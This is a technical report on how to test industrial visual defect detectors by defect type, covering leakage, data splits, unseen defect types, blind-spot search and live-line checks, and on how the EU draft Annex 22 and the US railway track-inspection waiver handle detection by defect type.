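*Snap, Segment, Deploy* (2025) applies most of this protocol to a wearable assistant for industrial workers. The paper damages only the test images, using blur, noise and changes in colour, brightness and contrast. Every defect appears in both the clean and the damaged set, so differences between defects cannot distort the comparison.

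Testing on degraded images can show that detection of one defect type depends far more on image quality than detection of another. Blur that spreads each point over four pixels can erase a crack two pixels wide but leave a stain 60 pixels wide almost unchanged.

Published results usually report only averages. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026), the mAP of three YOLO versions and RT-DETR fell steadily as the damage to COCO photographs got worse. Results from one set of images may not carry over to another. *YOLO Object Detectors for Robotics* (2026) found that changes in brightness caused serious trouble on its own photographs of tools but little on COCO. In *Visual Prompting Meets Feature Reconstruction-Based Anomaly Detection with Dual-Teacher Supervision* (2026), replacing the backgrounds in MVTec AD with random textures lowered the scores of popular anomaly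 detectors by 1.7 to 16 points and sometimes changed their ranking.

To measure how a detector handles unfamiliar image damage, the test must use kinds of damage that were absent from the training data. Piovano and colleagues, whose cracker study priced each kind of error, also trained their detectors with slanted and blurred copies added to the data, which raised the number of training images from 537 to 924. None of the three YOLO models lost any mAP50, and two gained about 0.01. The researchers say that this was not a pure test of robustness. A detector that was not trained on blurred images could do much worse when blur first appears, perhaps because a camera has worked loose. Although all three models had an mAP50 of 0.97 or more, they still mistook 26% to 29% of the over-baked crackers for normal ones.

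Artificially degrading images takes little effort, but someone has to choose realistic strengths. Real disturbances also come in combinations, such as the drifting light, overlapping products, dirty belt and camera vibration that Piovano and colleagues mention. Photographing the same specimens under several real conditions is more convincing but takes longer. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) used a public collection of such photographs, MVTec AD 2, to compare two versions of an anomaly detector. Under one changed lighting condition, the first version lost 5.1 points on recognising defective images and 4.3 on locating the defects. The second lost 1.7 and 9.3, so neither version lost less on both tasks. Each lighting condition had only 4 to 12 normal images per product, so any single difference is unreliable.

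A drop in the score does not show what to fix. In *From Method-Centric Optimisation to Failure-Oriented Robustness*, Zhou, Ang and colleagues (2026) trace failures in turbine-blade inspection to three sources: unsuitable training data, a training objective that rewards the wrong thing, and images that lost information before the detector received them. In one case where data was scarce, targeted data augmentation raised mAP50 from 0.290 to 0.599. In another, changing the training objective raised it from 0.588 to 0.710. The evidence for their remedy for degraded X-ray scans is weaker because they measured how closely the restored scans matched clean ones, not whether a detector found more defects in them.

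### Splitting by specimen, date and site

If a team assigns images to training and test sets at random, near-copies of one photograph can land in both. The detector then gets credit for recognising a picture it has already seen, a problem known as leakage. It can be measured:

leakage rate = test images with a near-copy in the training set / all test images

*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of data-centre hardware photographs, checks for near-copies shared between the training and test sets. It computes a 64-bit fingerprint of each image and treats two images as near-copies if their fingerprints differ in at most six bits. With a random split, 75% of the test images had a near-copy in the training set. Assigning each group of near-copies entirely to one set reduced this to zero.

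*Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) shows how leakage can inflate a score. In a collection of shop-product photographs, a random split left 60.5% of the test images with an identical copy in the training set. The model's accuracy was 43.8% on those images and 28.7% on the rest. Overall accuracy would be about 38%, nine points higher than on the images without a copy. Some of that gap may arise because products with many copies online are easier to recognise. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found some overlap between training and test images in every collection it analysed, including COCO.

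None of these three studies used images of defects, but inspection data has the same weakness. The GC10-DET experiment with altered copies may be an example. Fingerprints are a poor safeguard here because they can differ greatly between two photographs of one crack taken from different angles, and can be nearly the same for two different strips of clean steel. Splitting by a specimen number, recorded when the photograph is taken, is more reliable.

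Holding back whole specimens, later dates or entire sites answers different questions:

| Held back for testing | What is new to the detector | What a lower score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Specimens | The parts | It had memorised individual parts |
| The most recent months | The parts and the period | Lamps, tools or materials have changed |
| One site or camera | The parts, lighting and background | It relies on features of the old sites |

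A site split matters even for teams that have already analysed their detector's errors. Miller and colleagues compared benchmark photographs with images collected by robots, some of them in poor light, and found that the two older detectors they tested missed objects for significantly different reasons in the two sets of images. So the reasons a detector misses cracks at one site are a weak guide to how it will fail at another.

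A stricter split gives a lower score based on less data. A team with three sites has to train three times, holding out a different site each time, and gets only three results. A plant that will always use the same cameras learns more from the split by date.

### Leaving one defect type out

Production can create defects that nobody had seen when the team drew up its list of types. To simulate this, the team removes one known type from the training data, retrains the detector, tests it on that type, and does the same for each of the other types. It has to remove the images that contain the type, not only the labels, because an unlabeled crack in a training image trains the detector to treat cracks as background.

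A conventional detector can't label a defect as a type it wasn't trained on, so its AP for that type is zero by definition. The detection rate is the useful measure because it counts an alarm under any label.

A detector can miss most faults of a type it was not trained on, as a study outside inspection shows. *Data-quality monitoring of luminosity blocks with ATLAS Open Data* (2026) tested a model on faults in the monitoring data of a particle-physics experiment. The model detected 17.9% of the faults of a type left out of its training. When half of the synthetic training faults were generic, this rose to 33.8%. The "unseen" types were new patterns produced by familiar mechanisms, so a fault with a new cause could be even harder to detect.

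For images of defects, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *UniSpector*, held back 28 of the 111 defect types in Real-IAD, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects. Their models had help that a factory wouldn't have on the day a new defect appears:

| Model | Help with the new types | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World, fine-tuned on the other types | The name of each defect | 0.217 |
| UniSpector | Up to five example images of each defect | 0.691 |
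| YOLOv11, trained on all 111 types | None needed | 0.883 |

The last row comes from a different test set, so the gap is only a rough guide. On three further collections, where the products were also new, UniSpector's AP50 fell to between 0.141 and 0.328. Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in lighting, texture and the way the images were taken.

Anomaly detectors train only on good parts, so leaving a defect type out of the training data doesn't affect them. But they usually can't identify the type of defect they have found, and *A Comprehensive Survey for Real-World Industrial Defect Detection* (2025) notes that even the best pretrained networks often struggle with the change of setting when they are moved into industrial inspection. Deng's tests on tiny defects showed that anomaly detectors also miss defects.

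An inspection line can use both an anomaly detector and a classifier. Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing*, designed such a system to inspect the printing on electric shavers. The anomaly detector, trained on 50 good parts, checks whether anything is wrong, the classifier names the defect, and doubtful cases go to a person. The design is sensible but unproven, because they have tested the classifier on only 24 real images and have not yet reported results for the anomaly detector or for a defect type the classifier had never seen. They expect the classifier to give uncertain predictions for new types. In their test with two defect types, however, one version's estimate of uncertainty from lack of knowledge was zero throughout, which they think reflects the method and the small test set.

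Leaving each of ten defect types out of training in turn takes ten training runs. The results can also overstate how well the detector will find new types of defect. Scratches in the training data may help it find cracks, which look similar, but a new defect may resemble none of the ten types.

### Searching for blind spots automatically

The tests so far check for weaknesses that someone has thought of, but software can also search for subgroups with many errors. *VISLIX* (2025) points out that many such tools suit image classifiers better than object detectors, because they consider the whole image rather than each object and its surroundings.

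*HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a vision-language model to tag each image with properties such as the object's colour, its visibility and the sharpness of the picture. It then checks combinations of up to three tags and reports every group of at least ten examples in which the detector's average overlap with the real objects is at least 0.2 below its overall average. For YOLOv8 on street images of cars and pedestrians, it reported 4,808 such groups.

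Nobody can investigate 4,808 groups, and some of them probably arose by chance. Suppose a detector finds 80% of defects everywhere, so it has no blind spots. In a group of ten defects, it will find six or fewer about 12% of the time. Flagging such groups in a search through 1,000 separate groups of ten would therefore produce about 120 blind spots that don't exist.

Chen and colleagues found that four different detectors shared 86% of their worst groups on average, and they attribute this to the difficulty of the task. The overlap suggests that the same images are hard for every detector, but it doesn't prove that the tags explain why, since a few hard images can lower the score of every group they belong to.

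*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts by using a language model to propose conditions that might cause errors, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A vision-language model then scores how well each object or error fits the description, and the program keeps a condition only if errors become more common as the fit improves. On everyday images, 74% of its 102 conditions matched a failure pattern that experts had identified, compared with 36% of the 3,666 tag combinations from HiBug2.

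Those figures come from a favourable test. The team replaced all predictions outside the experts' patterns with correct answers, so the test data contained none of the stray errors found in real data. Labelling the patterns took 1,500 hours. These tools may also work less well on defects than on bicycles, because the search depends on describing the problem in words. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the detectors that relied on text descriptions of defects averaged an AP50 below 0.10.

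The best protection against chance patterns is to search one part of the data and check the findings on another. If the team in the example above collects 30 new defects for each of its 120 false blind spots, only about one of them will again score 60% or lower. A search also can't find failures in conditions that are missing from the images, such as wet rail.

### Checking the live line

All of these tests use stored images. On a working line, an inspector checks only the parts that trigger alarms, so missed defects pass uncounted with the good parts. If the number of alarms falls, the parts may have improved or the inspection lamp may be failing.

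One test is to send parts with known defects down the line without warning. This checks the whole chain, from lighting and camera to the alarm threshold, the reviewer and the mechanism that removes the part. Airport security uses a digital version, in which software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reacts. Doing the same for inspection would be cheaper than using real parts, but it would not test the camera or the lighting.

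Seeded parts are good at exposing sudden failures. Suppose a plant sends five cracked parts through each shift and stops the line if the detector misses two or more. At a normal detection rate of 95%, this happens by chance in about 2% of shifts. If a broken lamp cuts the rate to 50%, the line stops in 81% of shifts. Small drops in the detection rate take much longer to notice, and reusing the same five parts every day reveals little about how well the detector finds other cracks. The plant also has to make or save the defective parts, keep them out of the training data, and track each one so that it never reaches a customer.

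Seeded parts contain only the defects that someone chose, so a plant should also re-examine a sample of the parts that passed. A random sample is a very inefficient way to find rare defects. If one in 50,000 passed parts has a crack, a reviewer who checks 1,000 of them has a 2% chance of finding one.

Uneven sampling helps estimate how many cracks the detector missed. The reviewer can check every passed part on which the detector drew a crack box just below the alarm threshold, and one in a hundred of the other passed parts. Each missed crack found in the second group then stands for about a hundred. If the reviewer finds three in the first group and one in the second, the estimate is 103 missed cracks. This estimate is very rough, because one more or one fewer find in the second group would change it by 100, but it would indicate that most of the missed cracks did not come close to raising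 an alarm.

The reviewer also needs a better method than the camera, because a second look at the same photograph will miss any crack the photograph doesn't show. The sampled parts should go to ultrasound, X-ray or another method that can find such cracks. These checks are expensive, so a plant may be able to afford them only for parts whose failure could hurt someone.

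## What do regulators and standards ask for?

Two recent rule-making efforts deal directly with detection by defect type. A draft European annex on AI in medicine factories would ask companies to test a model on separate subgroups before using it. American railway regulators have let machines replace some human inspections, although the machines can detect only some kinds of defect. The regulators are collecting data on the results.

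### Europe's draft rules for medicine factories

Medicine manufacturers in Europe must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of quality rules that government inspectors enforce. On 7 July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of medicines inspectorates, opened a consultation on a new annex about AI (PIC/S, *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation*, 2025). The draft, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers AI models in tasks that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

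It applies only to models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. A trained YOLO detector normally meets both conditions. Generative AI does not qualify, so a factory could not use a vision-language model, like the one Wallace and colleagues tested on turbine cracks, to decide whether a vial is safe to sell.

A company that wanted a camera and an object detector to inspect glass vials would work through the draft's main requirements roughly as follows:

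1. Describe the intended use, including all common and rare variations in the images. An expert in the manufacturing process has to approve the description before acceptance testing starts.
2. Divide the possible inputs into subgroups "where applicable". The draft's examples include the site, the equipment, the product and the "types and severity of defects".
3. Choose metrics and set acceptance criteria, which may differ between subgroups. The criteria must be at least as high as the performance of the process that the model replaces.
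4. Collect test data that includes every subgroup, with enough examples in each to calculate the metrics with "adequate statistical confidence". Several experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests may be needed to check the labels.
5. Keep the test data away from the people who develop the model, and record each time anyone uses it. Objects from training or validation cannot appear in the final test, unless their features are independent.
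6. Run the test to a plan approved in advance, and justify any failed criterion or unused test data.

The draft's examples of metrics are the confusion matrix, sensitivity (another name for recall), specificity, accuracy, precision and F1. A company could add others, such as mAP, but all of the named metrics describe a detector at one threshold.

Much depends on how a company reads the flexible wording. Subgroups "may" follow defect types, and criteria "may" differ between them. A company could define subgroups by site alone, set one criterion for all defects, and argue that it had complied. The rule against a decrease has the same gap, because it does not specify whether the comparison has to hold for each subgroup. Suppose inspectors and a detector check the same 400 defective vials:

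| Defect | Test vials | Found by inspectors | Found by detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 40 | 38 (95%) | 30 (75%) |
| Scratch | 360 | 288 (80%) | 342 (95%) |
| All | 400 | 326 (81.5%) | 372 (93%) |

The detector beats the inspectors by more than 11 points overall but misses five times as many cracks, which can let microbes into the vial. It would pass a comparison of overall results but fail one by defect type. The company also needs the inspectors' results for each defect type, which many factories may never have measured.

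Finer subgroups make the test more informative but require many more defective vials. Six defect types, three severity grades and two sites give 36 subgroups. Showing a 95% detection rate in each by the zero-miss rule takes 36 × 59 = 2,124 defective vials, none of them from the training set. The draft gives no minimum number and, unlike the American handbook on POD curves, prescribes no statistical method, so a company has a reason to define few subgroups. An inspector could still ask why cracks and scratches are in the same subgroup.

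The rule about physical objects guards against leakage between training and test images, but the draft does not explain when features count as independent. Two unrelated marks on one vial might count, but two views of the same crack clearly would not. The draft also advises against generated test data, so a company that used virtual flaws in its final test would have to fully justify them.

ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, warned in its comments on the draft that readers could confuse two meanings of "validation". Machine learning developers use validation data to tune a model, while in the pharmaceutical industry validation means proving that a system works.

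### Reviewers, and changes after the test

Europe's draft Annex 22 lets a company test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The company then has to write the operator's responsibility into the intended use and monitor the operator's performance as it would in any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review every output. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, consultant Sachin Bhandari considers these requirements harder to meet than the testing requirements, because most teams have more practice in testing software than in showing that a person reviews consistently.

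Bhandari describes a client's AI tool that read reports of production problems and proposed a risk level for each. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable on its own. When the team compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had rated every problem at one site medium or low, though some should have been high. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but this site did packaging, and the tool scored reports low when they lacked words such as "sterile". The tool handled text and Bhandari gives no counts, but the example shows a systematic error in severity ratings that reviewers could not see by checking one case at a time.

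The draft's rules for a model already in use would help with such failures. The company has to consider a retest after any change to the model, the process or the inspected objects. It also has to monitor performance regularly, and the draft lists a change in lighting as something to watch for. The draft does not explain how to measure the detection rate on a working line. A company could do this by adding parts with known defects to the line or by re-examining some of the parts that passed.

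### Where the draft stands

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Bhandari. The consultation closed on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. In February the European Medicines Agency (2026), whose inspectors' working group drafted the text, expected publication by the end of the year. But *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (European Medicines Agency, 2026) sets the fourth quarter of 2026 as the group's target for giving the European Commission a final text, so publication could come later.

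The European Medicines Agency held a two-day workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with the first day open and the second limited to the drafting group. The programme, on the agency's *Good manufacturing practice* event page, concerned the ban on generative and adaptive models in critical tasks, a ban that many respondents to the consultation apparently wanted to relax. Experts answered questions about guardrails, human oversight and models that change after approval. None of the published questions concerned the clauses on subgroups, test size or physical objects, though the drafters could still change those clauses in response to the written comments.

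### Automated inspection of American railway track

The American dispute concerns machines that measure track geometry, such as the distance between the rails and how level they are, from a moving rail vehicle. The machines are good at detecting some kinds of defect and cannot detect others at all. They do not use an object detector, but the dispute is about the same problem as a missing row in a table of defect types.

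Federal rules require people to inspect busy main lines, and those with passenger trains, twice a week. In April 2025 the Association of American Railroads asked for permission to cut this to twice a month and add a monthly geometry inspection. The Federal Railroad Administration (2025) granted part of the request on 5 December, in a five-year waiver open to any railroad that meets its conditions:

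- People must still inspect the track once a week, and machines must measure all main track and sidings in the programme at least monthly.
- The railroad must protect trains from the most serious geometry defects as soon as a qualified person has validated the data, and from all others within 24 hours. The association had asked for 48 and 72 hours.
- The machines may find no more than 2.0 geometry defects per 100 miles tested, and no more than 0.1 that would require lowering the track by two or more speed classes. If either figure is higher, inspections by people go back to twice a week until it falls.
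- Each month the railroad must report every defect, with its type, its location and whether a machine or a person found it. It must also report any derailment within 24 hours.

The limits on defects per 100 miles concern the condition of the track, not how many defects the machine misses. A machine that missed half of the geometry defects would halve the figure, making the limit easier to meet. The agency has some protection because the equipment must meet federal standards, and the agency can run its own measuring vehicles over the same track, compare the results and pause the waiver.

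The figures are also averages over groups of lines that each railroad chooses. BNSF put about 23,900 miles of track into two groups. If the groups are equal in size, a monthly run over one of them could find almost 240 defects and stay within the limit, even if most were on a single line. BMWED, the union of track maintenance workers, objects that such broad groups can hide local problems.

Only six measurements count towards the limits: gauge, profile, alignment, crosslevel, warp and the speed limit for a curve. Broken fasteners, rotten ties and cracked joints do not count. The monthly reports cover these defects by type, so the agency will have the data for a breakdown, even though its pass mark does not include one.

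### A share of kinds is not a share of defects

BMWED's best-known claim is that machines can detect only 26% of track defects and that the other 74% need a person. The union's counts don't fit this. In the data that BNSF submitted before it started, people had found 7,142 defects, of which only 156 (2%) concerned geometry. The 26% is almost certainly a share of defect types, since unions have counted 23 types that inspectors must check and say that machines cover six of them (6 / 23 = 26%).

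The union's counts allow several other shares, which give very different impressions:

| What is counted | Machines' share, BNSF | Machines' share, Union Pacific |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of defect covered | 6 of 23 (26%) | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| All recorded defects | 719 of 7,861 (9%) | 35 of 680 (5%) |
| Recorded geometry defects | 719 of 875 (82%) | 35 of 51 (69%) |
| Geometry defects needing a drop of two or more speed classes | 10 of about 52 (19%) | not available |

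These shares assume that every machine finding was a geometry defect and that the two methods never recorded the same defect. Under these assumptions, the machines found most of the geometry defects on both railroads, but on BNSF people found about four times as many of the most serious ones as the machines did.

None of the shares is a detection rate, which would require knowing how many defects were actually present. The counts also depend on how often each method covered the track. BMWED adds that the machines recorded some defects repeatedly, and that inspectors found others days or weeks after a machine had passed. Some of those may have developed after the machine passed. A fairer test would compare both methods on the same track within a day or so, before repairs, and count how many defects of each kind found by one method were also found by the other.

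The shares also don't show how much danger each method removes, because a washed-out trackbed and a loose fastener count equally. The causes of derailments would be better evidence. The waiver requires railroads to analyse the cause of every track-caused derailment, but any one group of lines may have too few of these accidents to settle the question.

### The arguments for and against the waiver

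Railroads argue that machines find defects earlier, that fewer inspections on foot or by vehicle mean fewer injuries, and that inspectors could spend the time on riskier places. They also cite falling numbers of geometry defects in trials that began in 2018. In the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025), the railway agency's head, David Fink, says the technology catches things that human eyes miss. According to *Automated track inspection goes national*, by Aii, an advocacy group that favours the technology, a federal appeals court called the agency's earlier refusal to BNSF "arbitrary and capricious".

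The agency is more cautious in its letter. It says it needs data to confirm the claims about earlier detection, injuries and efficiency, but makes collecting that data optional. The earlier trials could not show whether fewer human inspections are safe, partly because several railroads never went below the required number.

The unions support more machine inspections but want them added to the twice-weekly visits. BMWED complains that Union Pacific and BNSF did not submit the full measurements, so outsiders cannot check what the machines could have detected. A CSX inspector told the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, that the machines cannot detect cracks in joints and switches, or other defects that appear quickly (*US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*, 2026). Twelve Democratic senators commented on the request, and a letter from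 the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2025) supports the technology but warns that looser inspection rules could increase risk.

The strongest objection concerns defects that appear quickly. If inspections are evenly spaced and always succeed, a new defect that only a person can detect goes unfound for an average of 1.75 days with two visits a week and 3.5 days with one. If each visit has a 50% chance of finding it, the averages are 5.25 and 10.5 days. Halving the visits doubles the delay in both cases, and more geometry runs would not shorten it. More careful weekly visits could make up part of the difference.

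Union Pacific started using the waiver on 29 March 2026, on about 2,200 miles of track, and BNSF followed on its southern lines on 5 April. The union BMWED has confirmation that both railroads cut visits to one a week on these lines. In the first month on BNSF's southern lines, people found 2,560 defects and machines found 157. BNSF's northern lines and CSX were due to follow in July. The union estimates that the waiver would then cover nearly a third of the largest railroads' track miles.

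Norfolk Southern's line through Altoona, Pennsylvania, came under the waiver on 2 August. Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026) reports four derailments just west of the city during the year, two of them after that date. The railroad told the newspaper that it had not reduced in-person visits in the region, so its safety record there, good or bad, is not evidence for or against reducing them. The agency makes the same point in its letter about any railroad that keeps its old schedule.

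### A rule for every kind of defect

Opponents have turned to Congress. The Secure Tracks Act, introduced in both chambers, would make the twice-weekly visits a legal requirement. A House amendment to a large transport bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, would also keep the visits and would bar waivers for inspection methods that miss any recognised defect condition. In June an article on the World Socialist Web Site described the bill as unlikely to pass in that form before transport funding expired at the end of September. The waiver was still in effect at Altoona at the end of October.

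A ban on inspection methods that miss any condition would be a very strict form of evaluation by type. Probably no single method could pass, since people struggle to see small changes in track geometry and the machines that measure geometry cannot detect a missing bolt. The ban would also exclude a camera system that found nearly every broken fastener, because photographs do not measure how the track behaves under load. The waiver already lets railroads submit camera data, with a description and, where applicable, a metric.

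A more workable rule would compare the whole combination of inspections with the one it replaces, much as the draft annex does for models, but separately for each kind of defect. A railroad would have to show that its new mix of visits and machines finds each kind at least as soon as the old mix did. The waiver would probably pass that test for geometry, where monthly machine runs add to the weekly visits. For fasteners, ties and joints, the railroad would have to show that one visit a week finds as much as two did.
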